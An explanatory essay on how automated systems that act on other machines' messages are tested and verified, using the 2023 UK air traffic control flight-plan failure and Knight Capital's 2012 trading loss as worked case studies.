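# Verifying decisions that machines make on other machines' messages, with no human in the loop

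## What it means to verify a decision made on another machine's message

A machine-to-machine decision is an action that one automated system takes on a message from another, with no person approving it first. When a shopper taps a card, for example, the shop's terminal sends a message to the bank's computer, which approves or refuses the payment before anyone at the bank could have read the request. Similarly, air traffic computers act on flight plans, trading programs act on orders and prices, cloud automation acts on status reports from other programs and, more recently, AI agents act on offers and payment requests from other agents. A message that triggers such an action is called a transactional input. Since nobody reviews the individual action, confidence in it has to come from tests and proofs completed before deployment and from any checks the program makes while it runs.

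People usually still have some role around these systems, and that role affects whether they can stop a bad action before it happens. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) grades systems partly by what the operator must do. Under partial autonomy, the operator keeps watching and must be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond when the system asks. Under high autonomy, the operator can leave the system alone within set circumstances. None of these operators approves an action before it happens. By contrast, in a hospital triage case study from *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), the system suggests diagnoses and investigations, but a clinician makes the final decision and can reject a bad suggestion. An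 operator who only watches may see a bad action once it is under way, and an operator on call hears of it only if some check fails, which may not happen if the message is false but well-formed.

### The vocabulary, with a program that pays invoices

Suppose a supplier's billing program sends invoices to a customer's payment program, which transfers the money automatically. A specification states precisely what the payment program must or must not do. Here, it might require that the program never pay the same invoice number twice and never pay an invoice for more than the purchase order allows. Verification is checking that the program meets these requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements match what the company needs. These two might not be enough, because a supplier could bill one delivery under two invoice numbers and be paid twice without the program violating either requirement.

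Testing means running the program on chosen or sampled inputs, such as ten thousand of last year's invoices, and checking the results. It can reveal a double payment but cannot rule one out on untested invoices. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds that testers can lack an adequate measure of coverage and that test data may poorly reflect the conditions in which the program is used.

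Formal verification replaces the sample with a mathematical proof about every input that satisfies stated assumptions. One way to get such a proof is model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a model of the system can reach. For the payment program, the states might record whether an invoice is new, approved, paid or entered in the ledger, and the model would let messages arrive twice and the computer restart at any moment. The tool would find the run in which the program sends the money, restarts before writing to the ledger, finds no record of the payment and pays again. An engineer can read this counterexample much like a bug report. Theorem proving instead builds a logical argument, and software checks each step. For the payment program, the argument might use induction to show that if no double payment has occurred after *n* messages, the next message cannot cause one.

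A runtime check is a test the program applies to each message or proposed action while it is running, such as checking the ledger before every transfer. It can compare the message only with information the program has at that moment. Alur and colleagues identify the lack of ground truth at run time as the limit of this kind of monitoring.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what verification can do. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program has the property, and a sound verifier, meaning one that never reports a false property as proved, can leave hard cases undecided.

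Proofs about particular programs now cover some ordinary software. Lean (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The AI then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result gives back the original, for data up to a stated size. A post on kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), describes an attempt to break that code. An AI agent with standard bug-hunting tools ran it more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified part. It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime library, which every Lean program relies on. The other was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. If the header of a 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would request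 that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file.

### Four questions about a message

The header in that file was correctly formatted but contained a false number, so a check of the format alone would not have caught the error. For the invoice, there are four separate things to check: whether the message is well formed, came from the stated sender, is current, and is true.

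The payment program can check a message's form on its own, using the agreed format to confirm that the amount is a number, that the date exists and that no field is missing. This check is limited because a correctly formatted message can still contain a combination of values that the receiving program's authors never considered, as a flight plan did when it stopped UK air traffic control's computers in 2023.

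The classic account of origin and currency is *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990), which gives rules for what a computer may conclude from a message. In this logic, "believes" means that the computer may act as though a statement is true. Under the rule on origin, if the payment program believes that it shares a secret key with the supplier, and it receives an invoice encrypted under that key, it may believe that the supplier once sent that invoice. The program can do the decryption itself, but the premise about the key has to come from outside. Somebody must have established whose key it is, and no third party can have obtained it.

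The word "once" matters because a thief or a faulty network can deliver a genuine March invoice again in June with its encryption intact. Burrows and colleagues therefore require the message to contain something fresh, which cannot have appeared in any earlier exchange, such as a timestamp or a random number that the payment program has just sent to the supplier and expects back. With a reliable clock or a record of the numbers it has sent, the receiver can check this alone too, and may conclude that the supplier still stands by the invoice. But the logic treats beliefs as stable for the length of an exchange. If the supplier cancels the invoice a minute after sending it, the timestamp is still recent, and the receiver cannot tell from the message that its content is out of date.

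Establishing that the invoice is true requires a different sort of premise. Burrows and colleagues describe a jurisdiction rule, under which the payment program may accept what the invoice says if it already accepts the supplier as an authority on the matter. Cryptography cannot supply that premise, so a designer has to assume it. Their example is a server that computers trust to generate good encryption keys, and they do not attempt to deal with untrustworthy parties. A supplier, however, has a financial interest in claiming that forty chairs reached the loading bay. The company can have its program compare the invoice with a record from the warehouse scanner. This is worth doing because two independent records are less likely to both be wrong, but the scanner's record is also a message, and all four questions apply to it.

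### Assumptions, guarantees and the joins between them

Designers can at least state as a condition what a program cannot check. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they state that if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) treats the pair (A, G) as a contract, which a component fulfils when its behaviour satisfies "A implies G". If A is false, any behaviour fulfils the contract. For example, a payment program that empties the company's account when it receives a duplicate invoice can still fulfil a contract that assumes there are no duplicates.

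Contracts let teams prove their components separately and then combine the proofs. The combined proof is valid when the sender's guarantee implies the receiver's assumption. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "bridge formula" for a statement that one component guarantees and the other assumes. The formula may mention only actions that the two components share. For example, a billing program and a payment program do not share the action of chairs arriving at a loading bay, so their combined proof cannot rely on a bridge formula about that arrival.

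A version of the payment program that keeps no ledger can be proved to pay every invoice exactly once, assuming that every invoice arrives exactly once. The billing program is proved to deliver every invoice at least once, because it resends each one until it gets an acknowledgement. Both proofs are correct, but if an acknowledgement is lost, a second copy of the invoice arrives and the customer pays twice. "At least once" is a weaker guarantee than "exactly once", and neither proof would have revealed the difference. The usual fix is to have the payment program remember invoice numbers, so that it no longer needs the stronger assumption, and then to prove it correct again.

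The gap can also be a matter of degree. Narter and colleagues analyse an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor program sends speed commands and the vehicle follows them to within half a metre per second. The target is for the vehicle to be at least one metre short of the obstacle a second later. If the obstacle is 4 metres away, the vehicle may travel at 3 metres per second at most, so the command must not exceed 2.5. A supervisor that guarantees only commands of "no more than 3" appears to meet the target, but the vehicle could travel at 3.5 metres per second and end up half a metre from the obstacle.

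In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found almost the same fault as in the invoice example in software with machine-checked proofs. They examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of looking, they found no errors in the protocols, but they did find 16 bugs, all caused by false assumptions and mostly located where verified code met unverified code.

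One of the three, Chapar, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In the researchers' test, a client set an entry to "NA" and then changed it to "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" in another entry. The network then delivered the first update again, the server applied it again, and a third client read "Reply" in one entry and "NA" in the other. Before applying an update, the server did check at runtime that it had already applied all the updates that should come before it. The duplicate was genuine and well formed but out of date, and an old update easily passes that check.

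The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample. The study is still good evidence for proof, since the researchers found many protocol errors in mature unverified systems and none in the verified ones. To catch the bugs that proof misses, they recommend testing the interfaces, and their own toolkit for this detects 13 of the 16.

Testing a component by itself tends to miss such faults. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) explains that testers replace the neighbouring systems with ideal stand-ins, which have no assumptions to break. Its example is a warehouse robot that must keep 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. The robot's perception system reports the worker's position within a stated error only while the robot turns slowly. If the steering program's developers did not know this, the program can meet its own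 requirement but turn fast and degrade the reports it acts on. Here the receiver breaks the sender's assumption, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of messages as flowing in one direction. The steering program can also go wrong by treating a reported position as exact and current, when both robot and worker have moved since the observation. The paper proposes calculating each new component's requirement from its neighbours' contracts, so that it automatically accounts for their assumptions, provided somebody has written them down.

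### Proving what an agent chooses, given what it believes

Nobody can model the world exactly, so another line of work proves something narrower. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) explains the idea, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the technical detail. Both papers study rational agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of information. The usual safety property, □¬bad, means that at every future moment nothing bad is the case. The researchers instead prove □**B**¬bad, which means that at every future moment the agent *believes* that nothing bad is the case. In practice, they show that the agent never chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe.

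To verify an agent's decisions, Dennis and colleagues list every kind of information that can reach the agent and have a model checker try all the combinations on the agent's actual code. For a cruise-control agent, these combinations included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. Another part of the system uses the two cars' positions, speeds and braking limits to calculate whether the distance is safe, and sends the agent a yes or no. The proof assumes that this calculation is right.

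In a second example, one robot searches a collapsed building for a trapped person and another lifts rubble. The lifter's code adds whatever the searcher reports to its own beliefs. Dennis and colleagues checked each robot separately, then combined the results on the assumption that every message arrives. They concluded that if the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. This result covers only what the robots believe. To prove that the searcher will *actually* find the person, they also had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move. They point out that the proof fails without this last assumption.

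Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the narrower property by comparing machines with people. We regard someone as having acted safely if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. The method also distinguishes an agent that knowingly chose danger from one that was wrong about its surroundings, which would help an accident investigator. However, Dennis and colleagues found the checking very slow, and the number of combinations grows with every input. The method also requires beliefs that an engineer can find in the code, so proofs about neural networks need other methods.

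Decisions made on other machines' messages pose a more basic difficulty, because the main danger is that the deciding machine has false information. Suppose a payment program has been proven never to pay an invoice that its information shows to be false. If the warehouse scanner records forty chairs that never came, the program will check the invoice against that record, find that they match, and pay without violating the proven property.

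## The valid flight plan that stopped UK air traffic control's computers in 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, a computer at the air traffic control centre in Swanwick, Hampshire, received the flight plan of an airliner that had left Los Angeles for Paris about four hours earlier. Within 20 seconds, it and its backup had both stopped. The fault was in how the receiving program read the plan. The plan itself would have passed all four checks that apply to a message, because it was well formed, came from the usual sender, was current, and correctly gave the route the aircraft was flying.

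NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace, describes the path of a flight plan in its final report on the failure. An airline files the plan with Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol's computers check the plan, convert it to a European format and send it to NATS four hours before the aircraft reaches UK airspace. A message switch, AMS-UK, passes it to a converter, FPRSA-R, which extracts the part of the route that crosses the UK and rewrites it for the National Airspace System (NAS), an older system that supplies the controllers' screens. At busy times FPRSA-R converts more than 800 plans an hour, and nobody approves them one by one.

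### How the program built an impossible route

A route is a sequence of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Eurocontrol's message contained two versions of the route. One was the version the airline had filed, which could leave out the waypoints along an airway by naming the airway and the points where the aircraft would join and leave it. The other was Eurocontrol's expanded list of 53 entries, which included those waypoints and gave a time for every entry.

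NATS (2023) explained the search in a preliminary report a week after the failure. FPRSA-R used the expanded list to find the points where the aircraft would enter and leave the UK. It then searched the filed route for those two names to extract the part between them. Airlines do not have to file the exit point. If it was missing, the program searched the filed route for each later waypoint on the expanded list in turn until it found a match.

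An independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, traced the search waypoint by waypoint in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The program found the entry point, APSOV, in the filed route, but not the exit point, SITET, or the next waypoint, ETRAT. It then searched for DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The airline had not filed Deauville, but it had filed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, and the program accepted the match. As a result, the program had the flight entering UK airspace at APSOV and leaving it at Devil's Lake, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

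The message listed the aircraft as passing Devil's Lake almost six hours before APSOV. Either the times or the order of the list would have been enough to distinguish Devil's Lake from Deauville, but the program searched by code. If Deauville had had a code of its own, the program would have continued to the next waypoint, a French one that the airline had filed, and processed the plan.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint. International standards keep duplicates far apart, which protects pilots and controllers who deal with one region at a time, but a program that searches a whole intercontinental route for a code can still match the wrong waypoint.

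NATS lists six attributes that a plan must have, as a minimum, to cause this failure:

- The route contains two waypoints with the same name.
- Both are outside UK airspace, one before the UK and one after it.
- One of them is close enough to the UK exit point for the search to reach it.
- The filed route includes the first of the two.
- The filed route omits the second.
- The filed route also omits the UK exit point.

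If any one of these had been missing, the converter would have processed the plan normally. Some are quite ordinary. Filed routes often lack an exit point, which is why the manufacturer had written the onward search.

### Why the backup stopped too

When the program ended up with a route that left the UK before entering it, it raised a critical exception, an error of last resort, and put itself into maintenance mode to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware.

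A backup like this is useful only when the two computers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each fails on one plan in a million. If the cause is a random hardware fault, both will fail on the same plan about once in a trillion plans. If the cause is something in the plan, both will fail once in a million plans, as often as one computer would without a backup.

The panel asked why the backup did not run different software. NATS does use different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but it told the panel that developing and approving a second program is expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that used a second program for flight plans. Separately written programs would probably share fewer faults, though they would still share some. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion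 Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 programs students had written separately from one specification. Across a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Restarting the converter, FPRSA-R, did not help either. AMS-UK removes a message from its queue only when the converter acknowledges it, and the converter had stopped before acknowledging the plan. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, AMS-UK sent the plan again and the converter stopped again. The operator set up a separate queue to hold messages back, but this affected only new arrivals, and the plan stayed at the front of the original queue. Since the staff believed that AMS-UK was sending nothing, they ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked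 for a more complex fault in the converter.

The log entry did not help the team see its mistake, because it showed that a problem had occurred and when, but did not identify the flight plan or describe the error. More detailed logs existed, but the team did not request them until 12:26, and the specialist at NATS did not recognise the fault message in them.

Meanwhile, controllers were working from stored data. NAS holds flight plans for the next four hours, but they go out of date as flights change their times and routes, and staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The stored data ran out at 12:32. Seven minutes later NATS called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both the switch and the converter and knew how they worked together. At 12:58 its engineers told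 the AMS-UK operator how to move the faulty plan into a separate queue, although nobody yet knew why it stopped the converter. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS says the system was fully restored at 14:32. The last traffic limits ended at 18:03.

NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure, but according to the CAA it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000, another 95,000 had delays of over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

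NATS defends the decision to stop the whole converter. If the program had simply skipped the plan, an aircraft might have arrived without any data on the controller's screen, and the program could not determine whether other plans had the same problem. The panel concluded instead that the design should have set such a plan aside and kept going. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented a plan that had already stopped the primary from reaching the backup. The panel's argument seems stronger, because a plan set aside for someone to enter by hand is not lost. An earlier version of the converter handled such plans this way.

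### What NATS had tested, and what it had missed

NATS chose Frequentis Comsoft in 2017 to replace a converter that dated from 2004. It formally required the new converter to calculate the UK part of a route from its entry and exit points, and it wrote a guide that described the steps in detail. One step would have prevented the failure by making the program ignore any matching waypoint that came before the UK entry point. But NATS had not made every step a separate formal requirement. The manufacturer based its detailed requirements on the guide, then missed this step when writing the code.

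Testing ended in August 2018, and the converter went into service that September. The testers had run many past and simulated flight plans through it and checked the overall output, but none of these tests depended on the missing step.

NATS and the manufacturer maintain that nobody could reasonably have found this combination of attributes before the converter went into service. The panel's criticism is that NATS had already described the correct behaviour, so the manufacturer should have coded and tested it, and NATS should have confirmed it on delivery, whether or not anyone had predicted the combination.

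In June 2024, a NATS engineer recreated the 2018 set-up in a simulator and gave the original software the plan from 28 August. That version also lacked the step from the guide, so its search went wrong in the same way. However, it then checked whether the exit came before the entry, found that it did, sent that one plan to staff for manual entry and carried on with the rest. The check had disappeared in 2021, when the manufacturer rewrote the code for matching entry and exit points as part of a change that let aircraft choose their routes more freely in the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick, in Scotland. NATS had never known that the check existed. Its acceptance tests of the new version covered more than 400,000 plans, some with duplicate waypoints, but none had all six attributes. The CAA audited neither version because it considered both unlikely to introduce significant safety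 risks.

This weakens the claim that the failure was unforeseeable. Whoever wrote the 2018 check needed only the rule that an aircraft enters a country's airspace before it leaves, and did not have to think of Deauville and Devil's Lake. A runtime check on that rule catches every error that puts the exit first, including errors nobody has imagined. The six attributes describe just one way of producing such an error.

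The same rule could have served as a specification for model checking. Let A be the UK entry point, E the exit point, B a later waypoint and X a name that occurs twice. Suppose the expanded route is X, A, E, X, B and the airline filed X, A, B. The program does not find E in the filed route, so it tries the next name, X, and finds it there before A. This short route has all six attributes.

A computer could find the fault by trying every case. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to fill five places from four names, 32 ways to choose which places the airline filed, and 10 ways to choose an entry and a later exit. That makes 327,680 cases, few enough to check in seconds. The model would have to allow repeated names, because a model in which every waypoint name was unique would pass the check even though the real program failed.

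In September 2023, NATS installed the manufacturer's repair, which fixes this particular error by stopping the search from going back past the entry point. In an addendum to its report, the panel welcomed the CAA's plan to make sure the converter also keeps running after processing errors that nobody has specified.

### What 15 million successful plans show

NATS also points out that the converter had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without a failure like this. The strength of that evidence can be calculated.

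Suppose that each plan independently has the same small probability *p* of stopping the system. The probability that *n* plans all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* have succeeded, a 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 0.05, because any larger *p* would make such a record even less likely. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

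With *n* = 15,000,000, the bound is 2 in 10 million per plan. NATS handles about 3 million plans a year, so the record is still consistent with up to 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. That is not very reassuring for a program whose failure can strand hundreds of thousands of people.

After the failure, people began citing the same figure as a probability. Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026), for example, describes the 2023 failure as a "one in 15 million" event. But one failure after 15 million plans is a single observation, consistent at 95% confidence with any true rate between about one in 4 million and one in 600 million.

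These calculations also treat the 15 million plans as trials of one program, although the program had changed. In its 2024 update, NATS argues that the figure still holds because the versions in use from 2018 to 2021 never received a plan of this kind. NATS had inferred this in its preliminary report because the primary and backup had never both failed before. The retest undermines that inference for the years before the rewrite, when the converter would have sent such a plan to staff and kept running.

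The version that failed had a shorter record. If it had processed about 6 million plans, the bound would be 5 failures in 10 million plans, or 1.5 a year. The acceptance tests are much weaker evidence, because even if the 400,000 test plans were a random sample of real traffic, their success would still be consistent with up to about 22 failures a year.

Above all, the rule of three assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Flight plans change with the weather, and airlines open new routes. The Los Angeles to Paris flight had operated before, but never with this combination of waypoints. The assumption does not hold at all against an attacker who knows of one bad plan in 15 million, because the attacker can choose to send that one.

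### Choosing which combinations to test

Testers can construct rare combinations instead of waiting for them to turn up in traffic. In combinatorial testing, they list the factors that might matter and choose a small set of tests that together cover every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more, up to some limit.

The evidence that a low limit is often enough comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. In the browser, a single condition was enough for 29% of failures, and one or two were enough for 76%. For the web server, the figures were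 42% and 70%. None of the failures needed more than six conditions, which is the number that NATS lists for FPRSA-R. The study covered only reported failures, so it may undercount failures that need more conditions.

If a tester describes flight plans by 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 38,760 ways to choose six of them, and each six can take 64 combinations of values, for 2,480,640 combinations in total. Each test fixes all 20 attributes and so covers 38,760 combinations at once, which means at least 64 tests are needed. A random test misses any particular combination with probability 63/64, so 940 random tests leave fewer than one combination uncovered on average. Some set of 940 tests must therefore cover them all. NATS used more than 400,000 plans in 2021 without producing the combination that stopped its computers in 2023.

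Choosing the attributes is difficult. A duplicate waypoint is an obvious one, and NATS tested plans that had them. The omission of the UK exit point from the filed route seems unimportant unless one knows how the program searches, and NATS did not examine the code. The attributes also depend on one another. For example, a route without duplicate names cannot have a duplicate on each side of the UK, so a tester must exclude impossible combinations while keeping unusual ones.

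Some failures depend on factors outside the message. On 8 September 2026 NAS itself corrupted some of its flight data, and more than 2,000 flights were late, cancelled or diverted. NATS (2026) traced the failure to an old, previously unknown software defect and found no connection with the 2023 failure. A higher-priority task had interrupted a request for an aircraft identification code. According to the NATS report, as quoted by Cyprus Mail, the update would have completed normally if the second request had arrived a millisecond earlier or later.

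No list of flight plan attributes would have included that timing. Model checking could find such a fault only if the interruption can occur in the model. Three months earlier, the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) had reported that all 34 recommendations from the 2023 review, including one on software assurance, were complete or part of continuing practice.

### Generating strange messages and comparing the readings

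Fuzzing relies less on the tester's imagination. A program generates many inputs, often by randomly changing valid ones, and runs the software on each to see whether it crashes. Barton Miller and colleagues introduced the method in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), in which random characters crashed or hung about a quarter or more of the standard programs they tried. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and make further changes to the inputs that reach new parts.

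Almost all random characters would fail FPRSA-R's format check, so a fuzzer has to make changes that leave the flight plan valid. It could, for example, copy one waypoint's name over another's. If Deauville had a unique code, the 53 entries in the plan of 28 August would allow 53 × 52 = 2,756 such changes. By the search logic that NATS describes, the converter would stop whenever a change gave ETRAT or Deauville the name of any of the 17 named waypoints that the airline had filed before APSOV. That is 34 of the 2,756 changes, or about one in 81, so the fuzzer would almost certainly have stopped the converter within a few hundred attempts. Its designer would still have had to think of duplicating names, and to start from a plan that crossed the UK without listing its exit point.

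A fuzzer easily detects a crash, but it may miss a plausible but wrong route produced by the converter. Differential testing can detect some of these errors without anyone working out the right answer in advance. Testers give the same input to two programs that should handle it the same way and investigate any difference in their output. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

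The June 2024 retest was in effect a differential test with one input. The 2018 software set the plan aside, whereas the 2021 software had stopped. If the manufacturer had run both versions on fuzzed plans before releasing the new one, the loss of the check would probably have shown up as a disagreement between them. Someone would then have had to distinguish that disagreement from the differences the rewrite was meant to introduce.

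Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence, because they may share the same error. The primary and backup converters ran identical software, so they would have agreed on every plan. Different versions can also run side by side in live service without anyone comparing them. This happened in 2012 at the trading firm Knight Capital, where two versions of its program read the same order message differently.

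## The order message that two versions of Knight Capital's program read differently in 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, both for customers and on its own account. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs filled 212 small customer orders and then kept trading. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares, almost none of which anyone had ordered, and Knight lost over $460 million.

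Knight settled the resulting case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in enough detail to follow step by step.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

The program, called SMARS, was an order router. It received a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent one or more child orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues to fill it. SMARS ran on eight servers.

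The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS to handle them. To mark these orders, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no field in the order message. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, so that "yes" would have only the new meaning.

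Knight began installing the new version on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, where "yes" still switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg no longer worked properly. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

Suppose a customer ordered 100 shares under the new scheme, and the order went to the eighth server:

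1. The message arrived with the flag correctly set to "yes".
2. The old code on the server started Power Peg.
3. Power Peg sent out a child order for 100 shares, and an exchange executed it. The customer now had all 100 shares.
4. Without a working count, Power Peg sent another child order, then another.

Another part of Knight's system registered that the customer's order had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. Meanwhile, the seven updated servers handled the same kind of message correctly.

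On average, each of the 212 orders led to about 19,000 trades of roughly 100 shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, because it had sold shares it did not have. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so other investors traded at prices that Knight's error had distorted.

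### A flag with two meanings

The 212 orders, like the flight plan from Los Angeles, would have passed all four checks on a message. They were well formed, came from real customers' brokers, were current, and correctly stated what the customers wanted. But the flag was "yes" in both 2003 and 2012, so the eighth server could not determine which meaning the sender intended.

One remedy is to put a version number in each message and have the receiver reject versions it does not know. Another is to give every new meaning a new field. In its documentation for Protocol Buffers, a widely used message format, Google tells programmers never to reuse a field's number. The format also lets them reserve old numbers so that the software refuses any attempt to reuse them. Programs often ignore fields they do not recognise, so with a new field the eighth server would probably have treated the order as an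 ordinary one. The customer might have missed the benefits of the scheme but would have received 100 shares.

The double meaning also made Knight's attempted repair fail. While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This brought Power Peg back on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it there. Returning to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad update because that version was working the day before, but Knight's previous version had not been receiving orders under the new scheme then.

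Any update made in stages leaves old and new code running side by side for a while, so a model of the system should include that period. With eight servers, each on the old or the new code, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. A model checker could send flagged orders to every server in each combination and check that SMARS never trades more shares than the customer ordered. The check would pass only when all eight servers had the new code and fail in the other 255 combinations, since one old server is enough to cause a failure. Knight would have learned from this not to accept flagged orders until someone had confirmed the eighth installation.

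### The server nobody checked

Nobody confirmed the installation. Knight had no written procedure for installing code in SMARS and did not require a second technician to review the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

Knight needed to test the servers themselves, because better testing of the new code would not have revealed that the eighth server was not running it. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have been enough, as would a test order that reached the eighth. If the system assigned orders to servers at random, a single test order would have had a seven-in-eight chance of missing that server, and Knight would have needed 23 orders for a 95% chance of reaching it. Addressing one test order to each server would have guaranteed reaching it.

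Knight also had a warning on the day. Some orders under the new scheme were for trading before the market opened. Between about 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, these orders caused an internal system to send a group of Knight staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards, although they named both the program and the function at fault.

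### The limits Knight had and the limit the law required

Most of Knight's controls on bad orders checked them before they reached SMARS, when the 212 orders were still correct. SMARS had a price control that stopped it from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid, as those prices stood when the parent order arrived. The control did not apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the opening, which included these 212. It would have been a weak defence anyway, since a trade of 100 shares at close to the market price looks normal, and the error showed only in the total.

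The total did appear in Knight's "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no program enforced it. If the unwanted position grew at an even pace, it passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw it growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, issued no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

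US law already required more than a screen. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to *prevent* orders from reaching the market if they are erroneous or would take a customer or the firm as a whole over a preset credit or capital limit. An order is erroneous if its price or size is out of bounds, alone or together with other orders over a short period, or if it appears to duplicate another order. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

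Knight had assessed itself against the rule in 2011 and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It verified the controls but did little to validate them, because nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster exercise, quoted prices based on it when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

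### What an exposure limit guarantees

A limit enforced before each order goes out is attractive partly because its effect is easy to prove. Let *E* be the firm's exposure, which is the value of its positions plus the value of sent orders that may still execute, and let *L* be the limit. Before sending an order of value *v*, a checking program confirms that *E* + *v* ≤ *L*, and otherwise blocks the order. If *E* starts below *L*, then by induction the firm's orders never take it above *L*, whatever is wrong with the program that generates them. The proof involves only a few lines of checking code, not the router.

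If prices then move against the firm by a fraction *m*, it loses about *mL* at most. Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion it had accumulated. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

The guarantee depends on how the firm calculates *E*. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these left out orders that had not yet executed. With a $2 million limit of this kind, a program with positions of $1.9 million could send a thousand orders worth $10,000 each before the first one executed. Every order would pass the check, and the firm could end up with positions of $11.9 million. Similarly, if eight servers each keep their own total, the firm's real limit is 8*L*.

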